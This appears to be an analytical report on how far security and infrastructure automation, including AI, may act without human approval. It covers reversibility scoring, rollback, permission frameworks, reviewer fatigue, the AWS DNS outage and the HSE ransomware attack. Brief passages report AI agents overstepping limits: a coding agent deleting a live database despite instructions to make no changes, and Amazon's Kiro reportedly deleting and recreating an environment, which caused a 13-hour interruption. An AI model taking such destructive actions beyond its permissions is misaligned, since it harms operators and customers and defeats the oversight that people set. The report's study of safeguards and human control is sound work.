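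GuardedAct scores an action on how much of the system it would affect (B), relative to the most disruptive option in that incident (B_max), and on how easily people can undo that type of action (r). The value of r is 0.90 for restoring an earlier configuration, 0.30 for shifting traffic elsewhere and 0.10 for a restart. By default, GuardedAct acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. It can therefore always restore a configuration without asking, but it can restart something without asking only if the restart would affect less than about 44% as much of the system as the most disruptive option.

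Comparing options only within one incident gives odd results. A restart that affects 4,000 customers passes if another option would affect 10,000, but a restart that affects five fails if another would affect ten. The score also omits p, the probability that the AI has identified a real problem.

### Ways to contain a mistake

If automated blocks expire on their own, a mistaken block ends even if nobody notices it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses such blocks in schools and universities, where many people can share one network address and a mistaken block can cut them all off. However, a real attacker also gets back in when the block expires. An eight-hour block gives staff more time to investigate than a one-hour block, but an unnoticed mistake lasts eight times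 as long.

Network engineers have long used changes that revert unless someone confirms them, a safeguard that involves no AI. On Juniper's routers, an engineer can apply new settings provisionally, and the router restores the old ones if the engineer doesn't confirm the change within ten minutes, the default limit. The router stores the old settings and runs the timer itself, so it can undo a change that has cut off the engineer's connection.

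Measurements can replace the engineer's confirmation. The AI system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) saves a network device's settings before changing them and restores them automatically if later checks fail or the network's health gets worse. This method misses mistakes that don't affect the measurements, which might include wrongly isolating a rarely used system, such as a backup line for emergency calls.

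A rollback can also go wrong if the software crashes halfway through an action and can't determine whether the action finished. Simply retrying could create a duplicate block, so Huynh and colleagues' prototype compares its records with the firewall. If it can't confirm what happened, it puts the incident on hold for a person.

Trying a change on a small part of a system first limits the damage it can do before someone undoes it. If CrowdStrike's faulty update had gone to 1% of the affected computers first, and someone had checked the results before continuing, it would have disrupted about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Containment is harder to test this way because an operator can't isolate only part of a server. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system instead tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation is meant to catch mistakes such as isolating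 the only working name server, which other machines need to find one another, but it can only catch mistakes that involve connections the copy includes.

A cap on how many machines the AI can isolate at once would address the kind of failure Optus suffered. Suppose a service has twenty servers and needs fifteen to meet demand. The operator could let the AI isolate five and require human approval for a sixth. If three servers were already down for maintenance, the AI could isolate only two, so the cap must account for other work in progress, as *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* proposes. Optus's routers each followed their own rule, so a cap would have required something to count disconnections across the whole network.

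Caps can delay containment of a real attack. If ransomware reached twelve of the twenty servers at once, seven of them would stay connected until a person responded.

Protected lists exempt particular machines or accounts altogether. Huynh and colleagues' prototype checks its list when an alert arrives and again just before it acts, in case staff have since added an address. Microsoft lets customers exempt whole ranges of addresses from Defender's automatic containment. This is convenient for a busy shared connection, but it also protects an attacker who uses an address in the range.

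Finally, an operator can record what the AI would have done without letting it act. If staff review 300 isolations that the AI would have carried out and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such actions are wrong, as long as future alerts resemble past ones. A company whose AI proposes two isolations a week would need almost three years to collect that many. Because the AI doesn't act during the trial, this method also can't reveal a chain reaction like the one in the Iberian blackout.

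There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work together. Huynh and colleagues' prototype combines expiring blocks, a protected list, rollback and a trial mode that leaves the firewall unchanged. It behaved as intended in all 96 functional tests, but those tests used simulated alerts on a single computer and didn't measure wrongful actions or service interruptions. Fixed rules chose the actions, and a small language model only gave advice. The model's advice met the researchers' automatic criteria in 18 of 30 cases, while prepared text met them in all 30.

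### Permission that depends on the circumstances

*SecODD* combines limits like these into a single set of permissions. It adapts an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in conditions that their makers have specified, such as on motorways in good weather. For a security AI, the conditions cover the asset, the time, the data and the action. The paper gives an example for a company's security team:

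| | The AI may act alone | The AI may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Computers and accounts used only for testing | Administrators' accounts on live systems, services that customers use |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, periods when changes are banned |
| Data | Public, internal or of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
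| Action | Observe, raise an alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke everyone's credentials, change rules that affect several organisations |

An action has to be permissible on all four counts. Isolating a test computer is normally allowed, for example, but not during a migration. The operator can also define exceptions, such as temporarily allowing the AI to isolate a live server when there is strong evidence of ransomware.

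The AI is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts alone if a rollback can restore the system within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes more serious actions that the operator has authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards. In the halted state, it loses nearly all its authority. Staff need at least two independent ways to halt the AI, in case an attack or a fault disables one.

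Staff have to rehearse the rollback, and if a rehearsal fails or takes too long, they suspend the AI's authority until a new test succeeds. This seems a good rule, because without a test operators can only guess at D. However, the time limit is measured from the start of the rollback. A two-minute rollback would pass a five-minute limit even if people took 40 minutes to notice the mistake and customers lost the service for 42 minutes.

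*SecODD* gives the example of an AI that mistakes a planned migration for ransomware while it is in the reversible state. The AI isolates the server, ends users' sessions, and freezes the account that the server's software uses to log in. A service that customers rely on stops working.

An audit then checks whether the action was within the AI's permissions, the records are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and the rollback worked. Only the first check fails, because the operator had not entered the migration into the permissions. *SecODD* holds the operator mainly responsible, but also faults the supplier for not testing such cases. If the AI keeps making this mistake on the same kind of machine, it loses its authority to act there.

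The example is not entirely consistent with the rest of the paper, which lists freezing the login account of critical software as a high-impact action. An AI in the reversible state should not have been able to do it, even with no migration under way. If the people who devised the categories can misclassify an action, a busy security team probably will too.

A second example shows why permissions need a cap. After maintenance, a clock runs slightly wrong, so many employees' one-time login codes stop working. The AI misclassifies the failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. *SecODD* recommends that two people approve any such action and that the AI use milder measures in the meantime, such as slowing login attempts.

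Both examples are hypothetical, and the passes and failures follow from the paper's own assumptions. Nobody has measured whether a security team that uses *SecODD* takes fewer wrongful actions or misses more threats.

### Restarting programs while copies carry the load

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has tested software that keeps the disruption from an action small enough for the action to be repeated. Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* that security specialists were very hesitant about such tools five years earlier because the tools might disrupt the services they protect. TNO's software follows fixed rules and uses no AI.

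TNO's method protects programs that run in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, regularly checks that each program responds and restarts the container if it doesn't. TNO places a small helper program next to each container to answer these checks. If the helper has received evidence of an attack, it stops answering, and Kubernetes replaces the container with a clean copy. This removes any malicious code from the container's memory and temporary files.

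In TNO's design, four copies of a web server share the work, so three can carry the load while one restarts, and a false alarm causes very little disruption. An automated helper restarts a copy only when it has evidence of both an attempt to break in or steal a password and an attempt to run malicious code. GuardedAct rates a restart as hard to undo, but with enough copies a restart has hardly any effect that would need undoing.

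Gijsen and colleagues ran two kinds of attack ten times each, with two rounds of attack and defence in every run. Every attack got in, and the software detected and removed every one. Detection took three to four seconds on average, and the restart took another nine or ten.

These tests did not include the four copies. Gijsen and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how the full design would perform against an attacker who hijacks the servers to mine cryptocurrency. For every attack speed they considered, they found settings that would keep at least 75% of the copies working and uninfected on average. If an attacker needed about ten minutes to break in, the software could take 18 seconds to check for and detect an infection. If the attacker needed only a minute and the infection spread within 15 seconds, the software had about three seconds. Detection alone took slightly longer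 than that in the tests, so the software might narrowly miss the 75% target against the fastest attack.

An average of 75% also allows total outages. All four copies could work for 18 hours a day and none for the other six, leaving customers without the service.

The experiments had other limits. The researchers wrote the attack scripts by hand instead of using the AI attacker they had planned. After five restarts, Kubernetes began to delay further ones, a built-in precaution against programs that keep crashing. An attacker who kept triggering restarts might therefore be able to take the service down. To avoid overreacting, the helper also ignored repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds. A restart doesn't repair the weakness that let the attacker in, so the same attack can continue indefinitely.

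Gijsen and colleagues think AI could help with that repair, but would keep it out of the part that restarts containers. They also want staff to be able to switch the software to monitor mode instantly and undo any changes an AI has made to its settings.

### What a rollback cannot restore

Rolling back a mistaken action doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Reconnecting a CT scanner doesn't restore brain tissue that a stroke patient lost while waiting for a scan. Even on an office network, reversible and irreversible actions are hard to separate. Vallabhaneni and colleagues count ending a user's session as reversible and wiping data as irreversible, but a user whose session ends can lose unsaved work.

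If a mistaken action does a fixed amount of harm F that no rollback can repair, the confidence threshold for acting cannot fall below F / (F + L), where L is the damage that acting would prevent in a real attack. Suppose stopping a chemical reactor ruins a batch worth $2 million, while an attack would cause $500,000 of preventable damage. The AI would need to be at least 80% sure of an attack before stopping the reactor, even if it could restart it immediately.

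Some industrial plants lose a lot of money or time when they are shut down suddenly. In February 2021, when a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, the local utility told Samsung to shut down its chip factory in Austin. Samsung later put the damage at about 71,000 wafers, worth around $300 million, and the factory took more than a month to return to normal. Some nuclear reactors can't restart for a day or more after a sudden shutdown, because xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Neither case involves AI, but an AI that wrongly shut down such a plant would cause similar losses.

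A rollback can also fail because its command has to cross the network that the original action cut off. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. The company's name servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they followed a fixed rule and withdrew from the internet. Engineers couldn't log in remotely, and many of their internal tools had stopped working, so they had to go to the data centres in person. The outage lasted about six hours. A timer on the isolated machine, as on Juniper's routers, avoids this problem, and so does a separate network for repairs. Operators who rehearse a rollback should disconnect the main network first.

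### When an AI may have more freedom

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for how much autonomy an AI should have: how much harm a mistake would do, whether people can reverse it, how soon someone has to act, whether anything independent of the AI can check its work, and whether an attacker could influence it. He considers reversibility the most important. He applies the criteria to typical security tasks:

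| Action | Most autonomy allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts and remove duplicates | Full | The AI changes nothing on the network |
| Block an address or slow a connection | Acts alone within set limits | The block expires, and staff check a sample afterwards |
| Isolate a live machine | Acts alone within set limits | Automatic restoration exists and has passed a test; otherwise a person approves |
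| Install an AI-written repair on live systems | Acts alone within set limits | A small trial, independent tests and automatic rollback |
| Retrain the AI on new data | A person decides first | Someone independent tests the result |

Retraining is in the last row because an attacker could tamper with the new data and so influence every later decision.

Limits on automated actions have to be technical. Ghanem describes an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 while under instructions to make no changes. The company restored its data from a saved copy. The vendor later introduced a separate test database, which would have protected the data whether or not the agent followed instructions.

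These criteria are Ghanem's own argument, and he reports no experiment. He leaves each operator to decide what counts as serious harm or a fast enough reversal, so two hospitals could apply the table to the same device and reach opposite conclusions. He also notes that physical systems would need separate treatment because their actions often can't be reversed.

### Does approving every action make reviewers careless?

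Ghanem argues that people who must approve a great many actions stop checking them properly. He would rather let the AI act within limits and have staff examine a sample afterwards. He presents the decline in attention as established, but lists the claim that sampling catches more mistakes as an untested hypothesis.

Ghanem's main support is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments which found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. The finding supports his concern about overloaded security teams, but it doesn't imply that a reviewer with few alerts and no other duties would become careless. He also cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and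 were more confident in it. Writing code with an AI's help is quite different from deciding whether the AI may disconnect a server.

More direct evidence comes from reviews of code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 such reviews by 400 people. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. But the AI agents may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. The reviewers also still withheld approval in most of their latest reviews.

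Some users stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevents mistakes.

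*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assistant's task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer forwarded, and a third group set rules in advance.

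| | Approve every action | AI reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who were asked to approve each action blocked the most. The rules did badly mainly because participants avoided making firm decisions when setting them. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An operator could make the same mistake by writing a careful policy that refers every difficult case to a tired analyst.

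Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of approvals. They also weren't security staff, and none of their decisions could cause an outage. Still, approving every action doesn't seem to make people careless right away.

Checking a small sample of actions afterwards also misses most mistakes. Suppose an AI takes 100 actions a day, five of them wrongful. Staff who carefully examine 20 and recognise 90% of the mistakes among them will find about one a day, or 18% of the total. A hurried reviewer who checks every action beforehand and catches only 30% of the mistakes still does better, and prevents those mistakes instead of discovering them later. Sampling can be the better method if the mistakes have a common cause that staff can fix, or if they are so easily reversed that few matter.

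Operators who keep human approval can make it more effective. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and that operators occasionally insert a proposal they know to be wrong. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests. The paper suggests that each request show whether the action is reversible. Reviewers could then spend more time on irreversible actions.

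Operators can also check reviewers' approval records. If 5% of an AI's proposals are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is about 0.6%, so a reviewer who has approved 100 in a row has almost certainly let a mistake through.

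## Automation withdrawn after an outage

After a rollback repairs the damage from a mistake, the operator still has to decide whether the software may act again. One of the best-documented recent decisions of this kind followed an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The automation that failed followed fixed rules and used no AI.

### How two AWS processes erased an address

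To reach an online service, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that software maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, the company's database service. One program regularly writes a plan of which addresses should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, carry out the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

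An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of the outage, one Enactor had to keep retrying and fell far behind. Another applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. By then the slow Enactor's check was out of date, so the slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main address record for the Northern Virginia region empty.

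A safeguard then prevented the Enactors from repairing the record. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the AWS engineer Craig Howard explained that every update also had to save a link to the previous plan, so that staff could roll back. The previous plan was gone, so that step failed, which made the whole update fail. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, lists rollback among five mechanisms that AWS had added for reliability and that together caused the outage.

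Staff restored the record by hand after about two and a half hours. They had to sort through hundreds of alarms, and some repair tools didn't work because they relied on the Enactors. Other AWS services that depend on DynamoDB took longer to recover, and the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

### What AWS required before switching it back on

About three hours after restoring the record, AWS finished disabling the DNS automation worldwide. Its engineers knew that two processes had collided but not exactly how, and Howard said the same thing could have happened in any region at any time. Switching the software off left the existing addresses in place. AWS couldn't easily add capacity while it was off, but it plans additions weeks or months ahead.

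Suppose that another outage would cost $100 million, and that the flaw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each day. Leaving the automation on would cost $100,000 a day on average, so switching it off would be worthwhile if the manual work and delayed updates cost less than that.

AWS required engineers to fix the flaw and add protections against applying incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. They had a tested fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October, and had the automation running everywhere by 28 October. Howard explains how AWS checked the fix, but not what the fix was or whether the additional protections were in place.

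Ordinary tests might run a million times without reproducing such a rare sequence of events. AWS therefore built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and a computer can search it for forbidden states. The company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped build the model and compare it with the software in use. The original design was sound, but later changes had introduced the flaw.

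AWS also withdrew a second automatic system during the outage. Like the first, it didn't use AI. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly check whether equipment is healthy and stop using anything that fails. New servers were entering service before their network connections were ready, so healthy equipment failed the checks. The software then wrongly removed so much capacity that some customers' applications couldn't handle their traffic.

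Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors, and enabled it again at 2:09 p.m., after the new servers' connections had recovered. AWS later said that it was adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. So it had turned automatic removal back on before the limit was ready, presumably because the cause of the false alarms was gone and a load balancer that can't avoid broken equipment is also a risk.

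### Amazon's coding agent

In a disputed case from December 2025, a system used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment."

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false."

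According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. In these cases, the engineers did not need a second person to approve their changes, although they normally would. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

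These accounts are partly compatible. The permissions determined how much damage anyone could do, and an engineer could have deleted the same system by hand. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro deleted it, and it's unclear whether a person would have done the same. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It did not announce that it was withdrawing Kiro. If the rule covers changes that an agent makes with an engineer's permissions, a person must now approve Kiro's changes to those systems. Amazon said it added safeguards to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. Learning from the event is a good reason to add them, since the same permissions on a more important system could have caused a serious outage.

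### A disputed approval rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. In one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

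Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool had no authority to make the change itself, and requiring a person to make it did not prevent the mistake.

The reports also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping business. If those restrictions applied to changes made with or without AI, Amazon's denial could be accurate even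 though AI-assisted work became slower. It's unclear whether the restrictions ended after 90 days.

### Operators that kept or widened automation

Some operators withdraw only the part that failed. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, uses a learned detector to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. In November 2025, a data file for the detector grew past a fixed limit and crashed Cloudflare's software, which made many websites unavailable. An older version of the software scored every visitor as a program, so websites that block programs turned away people. Engineers stopped distributing new files automatically and installed an earlier one, but Cloudflare kept the detector. CrowdStrike also kept automatic updates after its 2024 outage but began releasing them in stages.

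Waymo gave its software more freedom after a failure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars, which use AI, can treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many requests came in at once that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and resumed it the next day. It then announced an update to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day and that the main problem was the queue for human confirmation.

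Keeping automation after a first failure can also be disastrous. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after a fixed-rule system repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a faulty sensor. The system stayed in use, with instructions to pilots on how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346, and regulators then grounded the model. American regulators let it return after 20 months, with a revised system that compares two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilots.

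### Why people abandon a model that beats them

Operators might still overreact to a failure, because people seem to judge software's mistakes harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details.

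Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were. Others saw the model's results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's about ten more students, at $1 for each prediction close enough to the right answer. The model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

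People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it made better predictions. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people's average error was almost twice the model's. It also happened when the alternative was another person's predictions. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

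The effect wasn't always large. In the biggest study, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Part of the loss of confidence was reasonable, because seeing the model's results corrected an unrealistic expectation. In the same study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed six. They also expected to rank about 17 perfectly themselves, but participants averaged about two. Participants should have judged the model against their own performance, which was worse.

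An operator who turns off a security AI after a wrongful isolation could make the same mistake by comparing the AI with perfect software instead of with tired analysts. Omission bias could add to the reluctance. However, these participants risked a few dollars on predictions, and none had to keep a service running.

### A little control makes people more willing

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its predictions. In the first and third studies below, participants predicted students' percentiles in a mathematics test. In the second, they ranked states by number of airline passengers.

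| Study | Participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Second | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Third | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

The amount of control made little difference to how many people chose the model. In the third study, 71% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by only 2. In a further study, people who could adjust the model's predictions didn't lose confidence in it after it made mistakes.

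The type of control did affect accuracy. In the second study, people who could change 10 of the 20 predictions as much as they liked did no better than people who had to accept or reject the model entirely. People who could make only small changes to each prediction did somewhat better. This suggests that an operator should let staff make limited adjustments, such as shortening an isolation, instead of giving them a few unrestricted overrides. But a server disconnection is harder to adjust by degrees than a predicted test score, and nobody in these studies worked in a control room.

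Control could also reassure people without making the system safer. A button to stop an isolation might persuade a company to accept autonomous responses, but in a case as fast as QNET's, staff would hardly have time to press it.

Other research finds that people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments, with tasks that included making estimates about an image and forecasting songs' popularity. Ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate.

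These results are compatible if people trust software at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw its results. Operators are experienced professionals who compare software with their own judgement, so they are probably closer to the reluctant groups in both sets of studies.

### How much one failure should count

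A single outage can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what came before it. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that its automation has a serious flaw. Suppose also that flawed automation has a 50% chance of causing an outage in any year, and sound automation a 5% chance.

An outage in the first year raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 53%, so withdrawing the automation for an investigation seems sensible. If the first outage happens in the sixth year, the probability of a flaw is only about 4%, even after the outage. An operator who reacts just as strongly then is ignoring five years without an outage.

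Years of reliable operation count for much less if the software has changed. AWS's original design was sound and later changes introduced the flaw, so the record from before those changes was poor evidence about the version that failed. This problem is worse for AI products whose vendors update the model often. An investigation can also make the past record almost irrelevant. Once AWS knew that the flaw existed in every region, it had to consider how soon the flaw might cause another outage and how much it would cost to operate without the automation.

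The benefits of automation are hard to see. Howard remarked that customers don't notice a repair that prevents an outage. AWS publishes a list of its major failures but not of those its automation prevented. An operator could make the benefits somewhat easier to see by recording every automated action, checking a sample, and estimating what would have happened without those actions.

Other records would help to distinguish a sensible withdrawal from an overreaction:

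| Record | Suggests a sensible withdrawal | Suggests an overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses from the same flaw | The operator restricts the automation after these too | Only visible outages lead to restrictions |
| Results while the automation is off | Total losses fall, including those from missed threats | Losses rise, but the automation stays off |
| Conditions for its return | Staff write them down and restore it when it meets them | There are none, or it stays off after meeting them |
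| Similar mistakes by people | They lead to similar restrictions | People keep their full access |

A near miss is especially informative because it can reveal the same flaw as an outage without the public embarrassment. Operators would need to keep records of near misses and expectations before anything goes wrong, since both are difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

By these standards, AWS's withdrawal of its DNS automation looks sensible. AWS had a specific reason, published its conditions for restoring the automation, and restored it within about eight days. But it hasn't published how often the Enactors worked correctly or how staff performed without them.

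The published cases probably make operators look more reasonable than they are. A large cloud company has to explain a major outage to its customers, and it has the engineers to find and fix the cause. A small hospital would have no reason to announce that it put its security software in monitor mode after the software once wrongly isolated a device, and never switched it back.

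## Does caution about outages weaken defence?

A hospital that leaves its security software in monitor mode avoids wrongly isolating systems but also lets real attacks continue. The argument that such caution weakens defence combines three claims: operators restrict what AI may do, they restrict it more than the harm from mistakes justifies, and the restriction makes outcomes worse.

Operators clearly restrict AI. Most companies in Darktrace's survey require approval before it acts, and most grid control rooms use it only for advice. But fear of outages is just one of the reasons, and some companies have software that acts without approval because they never changed the default.

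Showing that the restrictions are excessive is harder, because operators rarely publish how much harm they think a wrongful action or a missed threat would do. Some settings look too strict. One description of Defender by Microsoft puts the confidence needed for automatic disruption above 99.99%, compared with 99% in the company's documentation. The higher threshold would make sense only if a wrongful action did at least 9,999 times as much harm as a missed threat, which can't be true of many office workstations. The higher figure may be partly marketing, or the two figures may measure different things.

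An excessive restriction may do little harm if an analyst reads the alert in time and disconnects the machine that the software wasn't allowed to disconnect. A sensible restriction can also turn out badly when an unlikely attack happens. A single disaster therefore can't show that an operator was too cautious, although it can show how much damage resulted from not acting.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

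In 2021, conventional, non-AI antivirus software at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) detected an attack but did nothing to stop it. The HSE runs the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. Its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which is named after the ransomware.

| Date in 2021 | What the attacker did | What the defenders did |
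|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Took over a workstation after an employee opened a malicious Excel file | Nothing |
| 31 March | Ran two tools that ransomware groups often use | The antivirus software detected both but was in monitor mode, so it blocked neither |
| 7 May | Reached the HSE's servers and began to use powerful accounts | Nobody dealt with the alerts |
| 8–12 May | Broke into seven hospitals | One hospital investigated, reset 4,500 passwords and contacted the HSE |
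| 13 May | Opened files on the HSE's systems | A supplier told the HSE about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and security staff asked for servers to be restarted |
| 14 May | Started the ransomware at about 1 a.m., at the HSE and six of the hospitals | The HSE switched off all its computer systems |

On 31 March the software detected Cobalt Strike, a tool that controls computers remotely, and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Security testers also use both, so an alarm about them can be a false positive, but it still deserves a prompt look.

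After the shutdown, doctors and nurses lost access to patient records and laboratory systems, and many went back to pen and paper. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data permanently without it. Even with the key, the HSE took until 21 September to recover all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. NetSec.news reported that the cost had passed €80 million (*Ransomware Attack on HSE in Ireland Has Cost More Than €80 Million*).

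The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares the HSE with other victims. The HSE took 57 days to detect the attack, compared with an average of 207, and 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70. It detected the attack faster because the ransomware made it obvious, not because of the HSE's defences.

Fear of outages could explain why the antivirus software was in monitor mode, but so could neglect. The first infected workstation hadn't received new virus definitions for more than a year. The HSE had only about 15 cybersecurity staff, who lacked the expertise for their jobs, and it had no effective way to monitor alerts across its network. If it had chosen monitor mode to protect its services, it would presumably have arranged for someone to read the software's reports.

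The HSE did not need autonomous response to stop this attack either. The attacker reached the servers 37 days after the alarm on 31 March, which was enough time for even a part-time analyst to investigate.

Monitor mode looks too cautious for these two tools on this workstation, whatever the reason for it. Suppose that needlessly blocking a program on one workstation costs €500, and that blocking these two had a 10% chance of preventing the €80 million attack. With hindsight, L is €8 million, so blocking was justified if the alarm had even a 1 in 16,000 chance of being right. But nobody could know in March that this intrusion would become a national emergency. If only one real intrusion in 1,000 becomes one, and the rest do no damage, L falls to €8,000 and the threshold rises to about 6%. An alarm about two tools that ransomware groups favour, on a computer used for ordinary work, would almost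 certainly have a better chance than that of being right.

Other organisations connected to the same network responded differently. At the hospital that reset its passwords, antivirus software had already deleted malicious files from several systems, and the ransomware never ran. After an alert on 13 May, the Department of Health called in specialists, who installed new security software on most of its systems. The software blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them.

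An automated tool that appears to have solved a problem can be worse than one that only reports it, if staff stop investigating as a result. At another hospital, antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems but failed to quarantine the files. The hospital asked its security supplier whether to worry, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the software had dealt with the threat. The hospital didn't investigate further, and the ransomware ran there four days later.

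Overall, these cases suggest that acting early helps, but people did most of the work in the successful ones. There are also too few of them to separate the effect of automatic blocking from that of a competent security team.

### Customers who let the software act

Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations* recommends Defender's "full" automation setting, which requires no approval for repairs. The company has reported that customers using this setting had 40% more malware samples removed than customers using lower levels of automation, counting only samples that it identified with high confidence.

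Customers choose their own level of automation, however, and the choice may reflect other differences between them. A company with a capable security team might be more willing to trust automation and also more likely to install Defender on all its devices, which would find more malware. A company under frequent attack might turn on full automation because it has so much malware to remove. Microsoft's *auto investigation & remediation* also announced that the default would switch from required approval to full automation for customers who had opted into public previews, and those customers are not typical.

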